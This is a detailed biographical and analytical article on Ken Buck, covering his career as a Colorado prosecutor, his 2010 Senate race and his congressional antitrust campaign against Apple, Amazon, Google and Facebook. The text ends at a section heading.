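# Ken Buck: Colorado prosecutor, Republican congressman and critic of Big Tech

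## Lawyer, prosecutor and Senate candidate, 1981 to 2014

Kenneth Robert Buck, born in 1959, is an American lawyer and Republican politician who represented Colorado's 4th congressional district in the US House of Representatives from January 3, 2015, until he resigned on March 22, 2024. Before that he was a federal prosecutor and the District Attorney of Weld County, north of Denver, and he narrowly lost a race for the US Senate in 2010. In Congress he became the leading House Republican working to strengthen antitrust law, the US laws against monopolization and anticompetitive mergers, for use against Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook.

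### Education and early posts

Buck earned a degree in politics from Princeton in 1981, writing his senior thesis on Saudi Arabia. He then moved to Wyoming, worked in the state legislature's service office, and graduated from the University of Wyoming's law school in 1985. The next year Dick Cheney, then Wyoming's congressman, hired him to work on the congressional investigation of the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Buck went on to the Justice Department in Washington, and in 1990 to the US Attorney's Office in Colorado, where he rose to chief of the criminal division. According to The Conference Board's *Congressman Ken Buck*, a short and friendly biography, he left government for a while in 2002 to become an executive at Hensel Phelps, a construction company in Greeley, the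 seat of Weld County.

Weld County voters elected Buck District Attorney in 2004, 2008 and 2012. Some accounts date his tenure from 2004, when he was first elected, and others from 2005. Colorado's district attorneys take office in the January after their election.

Buck, who later called himself a prosecutor at heart, spent most of these years deciding whom to charge with crimes. The president appoints a US attorney to run the prosecutors' office in each federal district. Assistant US attorneys build cases with agencies such as the FBI and present felonies to a grand jury, a panel of citizens that votes on whether to indict. An assistant can turn a case down, but the US attorney can overrule him. A district attorney is elected to decide which crimes to prosecute under state law in a county or judicial district. He has no such superior, and the voters are the main check on him.

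Charging someone requires stronger evidence than arresting them. Police need probable cause to make an arrest, but a district attorney must see a reasonable likelihood of persuading a jury beyond a reasonable doubt, as prosecutors explained in a case from another Colorado county that CBS News covered.

### The gun-dealer case and the reprimand

In 1998 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms brought Buck's office an investigation of a pawn shop in Aurora, outside Denver. The agents believed that the shop was selling guns through straw buyers, who fill out the paperwork in their own names for someone else, who then gets the gun without a background check. Buck declined to prosecute. According to *Ad targeting Buck misfires* (Kopel 2010), a defense of Buck against a television ad in the Senate campaign, Henry Solano, the US attorney at the time, backed him. Tom Strickland replaced Solano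 in April 1999, the day after the Columbine High School murders. Strickland, who had run for the Senate as a supporter of gun control, wanted to bring the case.

According to Kopel, no career prosecutor in the office would take the case, and Strickland gave it to two political appointees. Kopel is partisan on this matter, but Calhoun, drawing on the Denver Post's reporting, gave a similar account in a column for Voice Media Group: the case had major flaws, and none of the senior attorneys wanted it.

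Buck's trouble came from what he told people outside the office. He knew one of the shop's owners, Gregory Golyansky, from Republican Party events. When Strickland revived the case, Buck suggested several possible defense lawyers to Shawn Mitchell, a state legislator, as Westword's *Ken Buck would be easier to beat than Jane Norton* recounts. He also told one of the lawyers whom the defendants hired, Stephen Peters, about an internal memo that described the evidence as weak. (Westword has Buck writing the memo to a colleague, Stephanie Villafuerte. Kopel mentions a long memo on the case's problems and has Villafuerte writing it.)

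The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility investigated. In 2001 John Suthers, Strickland's successor, put a letter of reprimand in Buck's file and sent him to an ethics class. Buck left the office soon afterwards. The letter accused him of "reckless disregard" of his duty to keep client information confidential, according to a Denver Post passage reprinted by Daily Kos (2010), a partisan Democratic site. Kopel adds that Suthers found the conduct unintentional and that the class lasted a day.

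Buck said in his defense that the conversations took place before any indictment and were no different from the off-the-record talk that prosecutors and defense lawyers have all the time. He also said that prosecuting so weak a case would have been unethical. But he said he was "not proud" of the episode, and during the 2010 campaign The Washington Times (2010) reported that he had acknowledged he was wrong.

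A grand jury indicted three men and the company on 37 counts in 2000. Thirteen counts depended on a woman who said that she had bought 66 guns for her boyfriend, a convicted felon, and that the dealers knew it. The government had known for several years that she had serious mental health problems but told the defense only 19 days before trial. The trial judge barred her testimony. Kopel overstates the result when he claims that both the trial court and the appeals court found that prosecutors had illegally withheld evidence favorable to the defense. In *United States v. Golyanski* (2002), the Tenth Circuit agreed that the trial judge could penalize the late disclosure under his own orders, but it reversed the penalty because a postponement would have cured the harm. The trial judge had declined to find bad faith. The prosecution ended with Golyansky's plea to a single misdemeanor and, by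 Kopel's account, one day of probation.

Buck's estimate of the evidence looks fairly good in hindsight, but it excuses him less than his defenders suppose. The choice to go ahead was Strickland's, and reviewing the file was his prerogative as US attorney, as an account in Washington Monthly put it. A subordinate who loses that argument can refuse to work on the case or resign. The weakness of the case did not justify passing the office's doubts to the other side, as Buck did in a case against a man he knew socially. Golyansky gave at least $700 to Buck's Senate campaign about a decade later, which made for good attack ads but is poor evidence of a motive after so long.

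### District Attorney of Weld County

As District Attorney, Buck ran an office of more than sixty people. The Conference Board's biography credits him with a Juvenile Assessment Center that helped more than two thousand children and their families, and with a 50% fall in the county's crime rate. The biography gives no starting year or comparison for the fall in crime, and crime was falling in much of the country during his tenure, so the figure shows little about his work.

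The case that followed Buck longest was his 2006 decision not to charge a man whom a woman in Greeley had accused of raping her the year before. She had been drinking and had invited the man, a former partner, to her home. She told police that she passed in and out of consciousness, said no and tried to push him away. The man largely agreed with her account. According to Mother Jones' *The Ken Buck Rape Case* (2010), he told investigators he knew she was drunk and remembered her saying no three times, and in a recorded phone call he agreed that what he had done was rape. He also told police he thought she had invited him because she wanted to sleep with him.

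Buck said that he could bring only cases with a reasonable chance of conviction and that a jury would not convict in this one. He had several deputies and the Boulder County district attorney's office review the file, and he said the Boulder office agreed with him. The fullest account of the dispute is The Colorado Independent's *Buck's refusal to prosecute 2005 rape case reverberates in U.S. Senate race*, for which the woman supplied her own recording of a meeting with Buck. Greeley's police chief, Jerry Garner, told the paper that Buck had handled the case "exactly appropriately" and that it could never have succeeded in court. The detective on the case apparently disagreed, since he wrote in his report that he would request a felony summons for sexual assault. A police sergeant said in 2010 that the department had only asked the district attorney to review the matter.

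Mother Jones showed the police report to outside lawyers, who found the decision not to prosecute hard to understand. Michelle Anderson, a scholar of rape law, said that such cases usually involve two conflicting accounts, but that the accounts in this one agreed. Laurie Levenson, a criminal law professor, said that most prosecutors would love to start with statements like these, though she did not call a conviction certain. The two sides disagree about how much weight a jury would give a man's admissions after also hearing about alcohol, an invitation and a past relationship, and the disagreement remains unresolved because no jury ever heard the case.

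Buck's language made people suspect that his prediction about jurors reflected his own assumptions. In the recorded meeting he told the woman that it appeared she had invited the man over for sex, and he suggested that lingering ill will from their relationship gave her a motive to accuse him. He told the Greeley Tribune that a jury could well see "a case of buyer's remorse," and he called the facts "pitiful." In an editorial reprinted in The Colorado Independent's *Buck on rape case buyer's remorse comment taken out of context*, the Tribune supported his legal reasoning but criticized his words. In 2010 Buck told the Tribune that he had listed five or six reasons for expecting an acquittal, and that "remorse" referred to the earlier relationship, not the night in question. That reading narrows the remark but still attributes the accusation to regret.

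He did change how his office worked. Deana Davies, who coordinated a program for assault survivors in Greeley, told the Independent that Buck came to her group afterwards and asked how to do better. She said he also helped start a team of police, victims' advocates and others to review difficult sexual assault cases. The woman welcomed the team, but said she never received an apology, which would have been enough for her to let the matter drop.

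Two years later his office began a prosecution that won praise from groups that don't usually favor conservative Republicans. In July 2008 Allen Andrade beat Angie Zapata, an 18-year-old transgender woman, to death with a fire extinguisher in her Greeley apartment. Andrade said he snapped when he discovered that she was biologically male. Prosecutors answered that the two had spent three days together before the killing, and they cited his phone calls from jail, in which he had made hostile remarks about gay people. They charged him with a bias-motivated crime as well as murder. The Associated Press' *Man convicted of murdering transgender woman* (2009) described this as probably the first use of Colorado's bias-crime law for a transgender victim.

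The jury convicted Andrade on both charges in about two hours. First-degree murder carried a mandatory sentence of life without parole, so the bias charge would not affect how long he stayed in prison, although the judge later added sixty years for that and other offenses. Buck had chosen to bring the bias charge, and the Human Rights Campaign, a national gay rights organization, commended him for it, according to The Washington Times (2009). The Colorado Anti-Violence Program hailed him as a leader, as The Colorado Independent's *Anti-violence groups applaud Andrade murder and hate crime convictions* reports. The verdict came on April 22, 2009, six days before Buck announced for the Senate. In a headline that month, The Colorado Independent predicted that the prosecution would be a "mixed bag" for him as a candidate.

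### Operation Numbers Game

The raid on a Greeley tax office grew out of an identity theft investigation. In August 2008 a suspect told Weld County detectives that he had bought a false Social Security number to get work and that he filed his taxes through Amalia's Translation and Tax Service. Anyone who earns income in the United States owes tax on it, including people who may not legally work there. Those who cannot get a Social Security number file under a separate taxpayer number, which the Internal Revenue Service issues regardless of immigration status. The owner of Amalia's told the detectives that nearly all her clients with the separate number gave her a Social Security number belonging to somebody else.

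From this the detectives theorized that a client had probably worked under a false identity if his tax return carried the taxpayer number and his wage statement carried a Social Security number. In October they obtained a warrant for mismatched returns from 2006 and 2007. The owner filed her papers by client, not by year, so the officers took all of the roughly 5,000 client files, in forty-nine boxes, to the sheriff's office. They went through the files there and copied about 1,300. The sheriff's department and Buck's office called the investigation "Operation Numbers Game."

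Ramon Gutierrez, one of the clients whom Buck's office charged, asked a court to throw out the evidence from his file. The trial judge agreed. Buck appealed, but the Colorado Supreme Court ruled against him by four votes to three in *People v. Gutierrez* in December 2009. The majority first considered whether Gutierrez had a privacy interest in papers held by his tax preparer. Normally, someone who gives information to a third party takes the risk that the third party will pass it on, which is why the US Supreme Court had allowed the government to obtain bank records. The Colorado court held that tax returns are different because federal law and every state's law make them confidential, and because a preparer who discloses one without a court order or another legal exception commits a crime.

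Buck's office next argued that probable cause to believe the premises held evidence of crime was enough to search every file inside. The majority cited a US Supreme Court ruling that a warrant to search a tavern did not allow police to search each customer. It reasoned that each client had a separate privacy interest, so the police needed a reason to suspect that client. Their affidavit did not mention Gutierrez or accuse the tax service of wrongdoing, and a state revenue agent had told the detectives that the business was breaking no laws. Buck's office also conceded that a mismatch did not necessarily prove that someone had worked under a false number.

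Courts will often admit evidence from a defective warrant if the police relied on it in good faith. In the last and most damaging part of its ruling, the majority refused to do so, holding that no reasonably well-trained officer could have relied on this warrant. It also endorsed the trial judge's comparison with the general warrants that British customs officers used in colonial America.

Three justices dissented, which makes that last holding look harsh. One dissenter in *People v. Gutierrez* thought the affidavit gave good reason to expect evidence of identity theft in the office, that it probably implicated the preparer herself, and that officers would only glance at a return unless its numbers plainly conflicted. Other courts had approved searches of lawyers' and doctors' files on similar grounds, but in the cases he cited the police suspected the professional who kept the files. The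 majority had the stronger argument on that point, since both sides agreed that the affidavit alleged no crime by the tax service.

By then prosecutors had charged more than 70 people, according to The Washington Times (2009). About 60 cases collapsed once a judge excluded the evidence, but about 30 people had already pleaded guilty and faced deportation, according to Jurist's *Colorado high court rules tax office raid violated immigrants’ rights* (2009). (These figures do not quite add up, probably because they come from different counts.) In a companion case, the Colorado Supreme Court upheld an order that moved one of the prosecutions out of Buck's district, in a dispute over whether any part of the alleged crime had happened there. The American Civil Liberties Union sued separately on behalf of the tax service's clients. In December 2010 it won a permanent injunction that ordered officials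 to destroy every copy they had made, according to ACLU of Colorado's *Re Search Amalia's Translation and Tax Service*. The litigation cost the county about $150,000.

### The 2010 Senate race

Buck entered the race as a long shot. The party establishment favored Jane Norton, a former lieutenant governor with more money and twice his staff. He promised a "bottom-up" campaign with visits to all 64 counties, and he talked about the national debt, the 2008 bank bailout and President Obama's health care law. His campaign suited the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement against federal spending that began in 2009. Outside money also helped, including nearly $600,000 that Americans for Job Security, a business-backed group, spent on television ads supporting him. The political fund of Jim DeMint, a Republican senator from South Carolina, ran a radio ad for him in July, according to an analysis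 by the FEC, the federal campaign finance regulator. At the party's convention in May, he won 77% of the vote, according to The Green Papers' *Colorado 2010 Midterm Election*.

His relations with the movement were sometimes strained, however. He criticized Tom Tancredo, a former congressman whom many activists admired, and a microphone caught him asking someone to tell the "dumbasses at the Tea Party" to stop asking about Obama's birth certificate while he was on camera. He blamed the remark on exhaustion and frustration at how hard it was to keep the subject on the debt. Lu Busse, a Tea Party leader, objected to the wording and to his treating the movement as a uniform group. OnTheIssues' *Ken Buck on Principles & Values* quotes a later answer in which he called the Tea Party a legitimate political movement and said Republicans were "every bit as much to blame" as Democrats for the mess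 in Washington. By the time he left Congress, he was criticizing his own party much more harshly.

Norton criticized Buck over the reprimand, saying in a statement that she "didn't need an ethics class to know what's right" (Sherry, 2010, *Dems, primary foe scold Buck, say he's unfit for office*). The state's Democratic chairwoman, Pat Waak, called on him to resign as District Attorney and told Westword that she would rather run against him than against Norton. Buck replied that he had wanted the story in the open. He then gave his opponents another story to use against him by telling voters to choose him because "I do not wear high heels." He said he was answering a Norton ad that had questioned whether he was man enough to attack her himself.

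He won the primary on August 10 by 52% to 48%, but his support varied by county. According to the Colorado Secretary of State's *2010 Abstract of Votes Cast*, Norton carried Arapahoe County, in Denver's suburbs, by 25,392 votes to 20,667, and Buck made up the difference elsewhere, even in liberal Boulder.

His opponent in November was Michael Bennet, a Democrat whom the governor had appointed to a vacant seat in 2009. Outside groups spent more than $30 million on the race. Conservatives attacked Bennet for voting with his party's leaders 92% of the time. Democrats attacked Buck for opposing abortion even after rape or incest, and for having backed a "personhood" amendment to the state constitution that would have given legal rights to fetuses. He withdrew that support, reportedly after learning that the amendment would restrict some fertility treatment and contraception. Democrats also criticized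 his remarks against the Seventeenth Amendment, which lets voters rather than state legislatures choose senators. In October the 2006 rape case returned to the news, along with the recordings. RealClearPolling's *2010 Colorado Senate* (2010) treated those reports and a debate gaffe as setbacks in its October 20 race notes, but its notes ten days later had Buck slightly ahead again.

He lost by 29,896 votes. The Colorado Secretary of State's *2010 State of Colorado Abstract of Votes Cast* lists 854,685 votes for Bennet and 824,789 for Buck out of 1,777,668, or 48.1% to 46.4%. Buck later told the Denver Post that social issues were the main reason he lost. Exit polls are consistent with this, since they showed Bennet winning women by 17 points. *2010 Colorado Senate Race* (Candland, 2011) also cites the gender gap, along with campaign money and the effect of the primaries. Buck's explanation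 is plausible, but the margin was only 1.7 points and minor candidates together took more than three times that, so almost anything that moved a small share of voters could have decided the race.

### From the Senate race to the House

Buck won a third term as District Attorney in 2012 and in August 2013 filed to run for Colorado's other Senate seat, held by the Democrat Mark Udall. Early in 2014 Cory Gardner, the congressman for the 4th district, entered that race. Buck withdrew and ran for the House seat Gardner was giving up, which was much safer for a Republican. The main contest was the primary, which Buck won with 44% against three other candidates. In November he beat the Democrat, Vic Meyers, by 185,292 votes to 83,727, with 65% of the total. Michael Rourke, a deputy who had worked on the Gutierrez appeal, succeeded him as District Attorney.

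## Buck's argument against Big Tech

In Congress, Buck joined the House Judiciary Committee. His first subcommittees were immigration and crime, according to the Office of Rep. Ken Buck. In January 2019, after Democrats won the House, he became ranking member of the immigration subcommittee and an ordinary member of the antitrust subcommittee, according to the roster in the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Nadler & Ranking Member Collins Hold First Judiciary Committee Meeting* (2019). Jim Sensenbrenner of Wisconsin was the senior Republican on the antitrust subcommittee until he retired in January 2021. *Colorado Rep. Buck Takes GOP Lead In House Antitrust Panel* (Cole, 2021) reported on February 4 that Buck would succeed him.

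A ranking member leads the minority party's side of a committee or subcommittee, directs its staff, chooses its witnesses and speaks right after the chairman. The chairman decides what to investigate and when to vote, so the post matters most when the ranking member and chairman cooperate. The Washington Times (2020) reported that dozens of conservative activists had written to Jim Jordan, the full committee's top Republican, in support of Buck for the post. Axios' *Conservatives back Rep. Ken Buck for top GOP antitrust role* predicted that he would use it to help turn the subcommittee's ideas into bills.

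When Republicans regained the House, Buck was next in line to chair the subcommittee, but in January 2023 Jordan chose Thomas Massie, a libertarian from Kentucky. Massie had voted against stronger antitrust enforcement and had never served on the subcommittee, as Buck pointed out in Fox News' *Social media consequences are 'stunning, harmful'*.

### Antitrust law in brief

US antitrust law rests mainly on the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton Act of 1914. The Sherman Act forbids companies to conspire against competition, and it forbids a single company to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out rivals. A company that has a monopoly only because customers prefer its product breaks no law. The Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce these laws, and private parties can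 sue for three times their losses. Since the late 1970s courts have judged most cases by the "consumer welfare" standard, which in practice tends to mean asking whether prices rose or output fell. That test is hard to apply to services like Google's search engine and Facebook, which charge users nothing.

### The investigation and the Boulder hearing

The Judiciary Committee announced its investigation of Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook on June 3, 2019. Republicans joined it warily. At the first hearing, on June 11, Sensenbrenner submitted a statement cautioning against using antitrust law to break up the companies. The transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *Online Platforms and Market Power, Part 1* (2020), does not list Buck among the members present.

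Buck dates his change of mind to a subcommittee hearing in January 2020 at the University of Colorado's law school in Boulder, which he later called "a watershed moment for me." He was the only Republican who attended, and he expected to waste his time, according to Colorado Politics' *‘Crushed’* (2023). Executives of smaller companies described their dependence on the big ones. Kristen Daru of Tile, which makes small tags for finding lost belongings, impressed him most. She said Apple was competing with Tile while controlling the phones and the app store through which Tile reached its customers.

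The American Prospect (2023) described Buck as the hearing's real intended audience. That may be true, but Boulder was also in the district of Joe Neguse, the subcommittee's Democratic vice-chair, which is reason enough to hold a hearing there.

The subcommittee held seven hearings, interviewed more than 240 people and collected 1,287,997 documents, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets* (2020). Google's parent company supplied 1,135,398 of the documents, or 88%, and the staff warned against mistaking volume for quality. The four chief executives testified for nearly six hours in the summer of 2020. The committee's Republican ranking members had signed the original demands for information alongside the Democratic chairmen, so the companies could not easily dismiss the inquiry as partisan.

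The Democratic staff released its 450-page report on October 6, 2020 (Crowell & Moring, *House Antitrust Digital Markets Report Proposes Vast Overhaul of Antitrust Law*, 2020). The full committee adopted it the following April, which may be why some accounts date it to 2021. The staff concluded that each company controlled a channel that other businesses needed to reach customers, and had used that control to favor its own products and to buy, copy or cut off possible rivals.

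No Republican signed the report from the House tech antitrust probe. Buck said that he agreed with "about 330 pages" of it and that the parties often agree on a problem but differ on the solution, according to Axios' *House tech antitrust probe set to reach three separate conclusions* (2020). Jim Jordan prepared a separate report about bias against conservatives.

### The Third Way

In *The Third Way*, Buck accepted almost all of the Democrats' factual findings and called many of them "undeniable." Three other Republicans, Doug Collins, Matt Gaetz and Andy Biggs, also signed it. Most of the 19-page paper goes through the Democrats' proposed remedies one at a time, sorting them into those the signers accepted, those they wanted Congress to study and those they would not support.

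They accepted larger budgets for the antitrust agencies without reservation. The FTC had about $330 million a year for both antitrust and consumer protection across the entire economy, and the Antitrust Division had $180 million. They also accepted a lower burden of proof in merger cases and agreed that the government should not have to define a market precisely when it has direct proof of market power, a position the agencies' guidelines already took.

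Their support for data portability and interoperability was more hesitant. Portability lets a user take personal data to a competing service. Interoperability goes further by making competing services work together, so that a user of one could exchange messages with a user of another. Buck endorsed both in principle, but he advised conservatives to consider "very limited" legislation modeled on the right to keep a phone number when changing carriers. That model fits portability much better than interoperability, and it understates the difficulty even of portability, because a phone number is one short item in a standard format, whereas a Facebook account is full of other people's messages and photographs.

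The proposals marked for study were mostly changes to what counts as illegal monopolization. One concerned predatory pricing, in which a company sells below cost to drive out rivals. The Supreme Court requires a plaintiff to show that the company could later recover its losses. Buck thought this burden "virtually insurmountable" but wanted more hearings before anyone drafted a bill. Another proposal would have revived the essential facilities doctrine, under which a monopolist must give competitors reasonable access to something they cannot do without. Buck agreed that the platforms were vital to other businesses but warned conservatives against letting agencies manage the terms of access. He was also unsure about overturning *Ohio v. American Express*, a 2018 Supreme Court ruling that makes it harder to sue companies serving two groups at once, such as merchants and cardholders.

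One proposal in the same group would presume that mergers above certain market shares are illegal unless the companies prove otherwise. Buck gave the thresholds as 40% for a seller and 25% for a buyer. He thought these far too low and worried that they would block harmless acquisitions by companies like Walmart and Verizon, which face plenty of competition.

Structural separation was first on the list of rejected proposals. The Democrats had compared it to the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Buck called the proposal a "thinly veiled call to break up Big Tech firms." But he also wrote approvingly of the Hepburn Act of 1906, which forced railroads out of coal mining because they were using their control of the tracks against independent mines, and suggested that Congress could consider something similar for the platforms. The railroad law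 was a structural separation, so his objection was weaker than it first appears.

He rejected nondiscrimination rules, which would require a platform to treat rivals' products like its own. He called the goal "laudable" but expected the government to decide what equal treatment meant, as he thought it had under the Obama administration's net neutrality rules for internet providers. He also opposed banning arbitration clauses, which keep disputes out of court, and making class actions easier. He saw these ideas as a favor to trial lawyers, and he trusted public agencies more than private plaintiffs seeking triple damages. He preferred "the scalpel of antitrust" to "the chainsaw of regulation," the report's best-known phrase. The next year, as ranking member, he used the same image in an opening statement, which Vote Smart's *Ranking Member Buck Lays Out Bipartisan Solutions* reproduces in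 part.

### Why the government struggles to stop a merger like Instagram's

Buck's most developed argument was about mergers. One example he used was Facebook's 2012 purchase of Instagram, then a young photo-sharing app. The House Judiciary Committee had obtained messages in which Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, agreed with an engineer that Instagram was a threat. Zuckerberg also remarked that Facebook "can likely always just buy any competitive startups." The FTC did not block the purchase, which was the only one of Facebook's nearly 100 acquisitions that the agency examined at length.

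In an ordinary merger case, the government defines a market, adds up the two companies' shares of it and predicts what will happen to prices. This approach doesn't work well for Facebook's purchase of Instagram. Both services were free, so nobody could point to a likely price increase, and a startup rarely has much market share to add to the buyer's. The government has to argue instead that, without the merger, the startup would have grown into a serious competitor. By Buck's account, courts then want proof that the startup would probably have entered the larger company's market, that it was uniquely placed to do so and that its entry would have significantly weakened the larger company.

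Evidence from after the purchase helps only a little. A 2018 internal Facebook memo described competition among the company's own products as greater than competition from any other firm. A former Instagram employee told the Democratic staff that Zuckerberg had made clear that Instagram should not compete with Facebook. Instagram had evidently become strong enough to worry its owner. But by then it had received six years of Facebook's backing, and nobody can know how successful it would have been alone.

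Buck wanted Congress to remind judges and regulators of the Clayton Act's wording. The act covers any merger whose effect "may be" to lessen competition substantially, and it does not mention prices. Under his reading, harm to innovation, quality or choice would count, and the agencies could challenge a deal without proving as much about the startup's future. This seems a fair reading of the text, but he never said how much proof would be enough, which a judge would need to know.

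Buck would not go as far as the Democrats, who wanted to presume that any further acquisition by the dominant platforms was illegal. Many founders build a company to sell it, and he feared that investors would stop funding startups if the richest buyers disappeared. But some venture capitalists had told the Democratic staff that they already avoided startups competing with the big platforms. Both could be true, since a startup that adds a feature to Google's products needs Google as a buyer, while one that hopes to replace Google needs protection from it. Merger rules involve a tradeoff between these two kinds of startup, and neither side tried to measure it.

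Conservative critics thought Buck had conceded too much. In January 2021 two dozen of them, including the law professor Richard Epstein and the anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist, signed a letter organized by the Committee for Justice (2021), a conservative legal group. They thanked Buck for not signing the majority report but objected to several points he had accepted from it. One was that the four companies had bought more than 500 others since 1998. The critics calculated that this was fewer than six a year for each company and only 0.06% of acquisitions worldwide. They also said the agencies had lost just four cases in a decade, which suggested to them that existing law gave enforcers enough power.

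These figures do not rebut Buck's argument. One purchase of the right startup can protect a monopoly, however many other companies are sold worldwide. The agencies may lose few cases because the law is strong, or because they bring only the cases they are sure to win. The critics had a stronger point when they warned that a lighter burden of proof would apply to every industry. Buck had made the same objection to the Democrats' market-share thresholds, but his own reading of the Clayton Act would not be limited to technology companies either.

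The letter also exposed a split among conservatives. The executive director of the American Conservative Union signed it, a few weeks after the organization's chairman had backed Buck for ranking member.

### Competing with the owner of the store

Buck's other main complaint was that the companies both ran marketplaces and competed in them. His simplest example was music streaming. Apple sold Apple Music for $9.99 a month and charged Spotify a 30% fee on subscriptions bought through the App Store. Buck wrote that people who signed up for Spotify on an Apple device had to pay $12.99.

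When Spotify charges $12.99, Apple takes 30%, or $3.90, and Spotify keeps $9.09. Apple Music costs $9.99, so Spotify's customer pays $3 more, yet Spotify receives 90 cents less than Apple does. If Spotify matched Apple's price, it would keep only $6.99. To receive $9.99, it would have to charge about $14.27. Apple can therefore undercut a rival even if it is no better at running a music service.

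The example omits that Apple spends money on the App Store, which makes some fee reasonable. It also omits that Apple's commission on subscriptions dropped to 15% after a customer's first year, and that customers could avoid the fee by signing up on Spotify's website. Still, Apple has a conflict of interest, because it sets a fee that its competitor has to pay and it does not.

Buck had more trouble with the remedy. He discussed the App Store fee under predatory pricing, but nothing in his account suggests that Apple sold music below cost; it was instead raising a rival's costs. A nondiscrimination rule deals with that problem most directly, but he had rejected that proposal. In 2020 he was left hoping that better-funded agencies would win cases under laws that he said the courts had made very hard to use.

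Tile's position was similar. Apple installed its free Find My app on every new device, and at the time of *The Third Way* it was reportedly developing its own tracking tag. Amazon was using data from the independent sellers on its site to decide which products to launch itself. It publicly called these sellers partners but referred to them as "internal competitors" in its own documents. The Democratic staff had estimated that about 850,000 sellers depended on Amazon for their entire income, by applying the 37% found in a survey of sellers to all 2.3 million of them. Buck said the staff had "documented" this figure.

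### Censorship and *Crushed*

*The Third Way* also criticized the Democrats for ignoring what Buck regarded as censorship of conservatives. He wrote that Google had cut off advertising income to conservative outlets, including The Federalist, and that Amazon had excluded two Christian conservative groups from a program that passed donations to charities. He blamed monopoly for this and claimed that such problems "would not exist" in a competitive market.

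Buck expanded the complaint in *Crushed: Big Tech's War on Free Speech*, published on January 17, 2023. He borrows the idea of a "marketplace of ideas" from John Stuart Mill and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who thought that opinions should compete freely so that people can judge them. Buck argues that a company that controls what people see can distort that competition, just as a company that controls a store can distort the sale of goods. He adds that silencing a liberal would be as dangerous as silencing a conservative, although nearly all the cases in his opening chapter involve conservatives.

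Buck's strongest example is from October 2020, when the New York Post published a story based on emails from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Facebook reduced the story's distribution. Twitter blocked links to it and locked the newspaper's account for two weeks. Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, later called this a mistake. Buck suggests, without offering evidence, that the suppression might have changed the result of the presidential election.

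The case also fits poorly with his theory of monopoly. Buck concedes that Twitter had far lower profits and market value than the other four companies, yet it went much further than Facebook in suppressing speech. If a smaller company suppresses more speech than a larger one, market power cannot be the main cause. More competition would help banned users by giving them other places to go, but each service could still remove whatever it liked. The First Amendment does not prevent that, because it restrains the government and not private companies.

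*Crushed* also covers mergers, prices and lobbying. In a newspaper excerpt from the book, Buck (2023) reports that Meta spent $20 million on lobbying in 2021 and Amazon spent $19 million. He then lists Democratic leaders whose relatives worked for the companies or invested in them. These ties are fair to criticize, but he comes close to treating them as proof that the leaders were protecting the companies. He is again careless with numbers when he claims that Nancy Pelosi's husband made $5.2 million on Alphabet stock options "without spending a penny," since that figure doesn't subtract what the options cost.

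### The free-market defense

Buck had come to Congress as an opponent of government interference in business, and he admitted that his new cause was in tension with that view. In an April 2022 interview with ProMarket, he called himself a free-market Republican more than a pro-business one and said he asked himself every day, "What am I doing?" He argued that markets normally correct themselves, but that the big technology companies had grown too dominant for that to happen. He wanted government to step in once, as a "reset," so that competition could resume. He firmly opposed a permanent commission to supervise the platforms as the government had once supervised the railroads. He also gave a more personal reason, describing himself as "a prosecutor pretending to be a Congressman" who saw victims worth fighting for.

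Buck relied on a real distinction between regulation and antitrust enforcement. A regulator writes detailed rules in advance and supervises companies indefinitely, whereas an antitrust enforcer has to prove in court that a particular company broke a general law, and can then leave the market alone. Someone who distrusts bureaucrats can therefore consistently prefer antitrust enforcement.

But he did not always keep to it. NetChoice, a tech industry group with an obvious interest in discrediting him, identifies some awkward passages in its attack on *Crushed*, *Ken Buck Sounds More Like a Progressive Politician*. In one, Buck proposes to waive the antitrust laws so that newspapers can bargain jointly with Google. This would let competitors fix terms together, which is the kind of conduct antitrust law exists to prevent. According to NetChoice, he also holds up the European Union's data protection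 law, which is clearly regulation, as a model.

Buck's own habits also complicate his argument. He told Colorado Politics that he did not shop at Amazon and that he searched with DuckDuckGo, which might take two seconds longer. If Buck can give up Google so easily, its users are not as trapped as its 94% share of searches suggests. The businesses that testified in Boulder had less choice, since a company that makes iPhone apps cannot avoid Apple. Buck's case is much stronger when applied to those businesses than to ordinary users.

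### Would his plan have led to the same regulation?

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group skeptical of new antitrust rules, raised a more serious objection in *Congressman Buck's Third Way*. It argued that Buck's plan would lead, slightly less directly, to much the same result as the Democrats' plan and would probably require price controls. The critics who signed the January 2021 letter had a similar fear.

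The center named four proposals as Buck's most significant: applying the essential facilities doctrine to platforms, requiring interoperability, banning self-preferencing and banning sales below cost. Buck had accepted only interoperability, with the reservations described above. He had marked essential facilities and below-cost selling for further study, as Freshfields' *Is antitrust reform on the horizon?* also reports. He had rejected the nondiscrimination rules that would have banned self-preferencing.

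The mistake is understandable, because Buck put the proposals for study under the heading "Common Ground" and agreed at length with the complaints behind them. The center was also right that what he did accept would be difficult to carry out. If the law requires Facebook to connect with its competitors, someone has to set the terms, and a dispute over those terms can quickly become a dispute over price. The objection is mostly wrong about *The Third Way*, but it fits Buck's later position better. In 2021 he co-sponsored a bill to ban the self-preferencing that he had declined to regulate the year before.

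## Bills on competition and artificial intelligence, 2021 to 2024

On February 27, 2021, less than five months after *The Third Way* rejected breakups, Buck called for them at the Conservative Political Action Conference (CPAC). He said that Amazon should not make products that compete with those of its sellers, and that Apple should not compete with the apps in its store. He also hoped that competition would deal "to a certain extent" with censorship, according to ProMarket (2021). Facebook and Twitter had banned Donald Trump in January, and Buck said conservatives would never get "a fair shot" from the companies.

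The Trump bans probably explain, at least in part, why Buck now wanted a stronger remedy, since the complaint about Amazon and Apple was already in *The Third Way*. Darrell Issa, a California Republican who shared the stage, called the companies monopolies but opposed breaking them up. He pointed out that Internet Explorer, Microsoft's once-dominant browser, had lost to better rivals. But the government had sued Microsoft and restricted its conduct while some of those rivals were getting started, which weakens his example.

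### The six bills of June 2021

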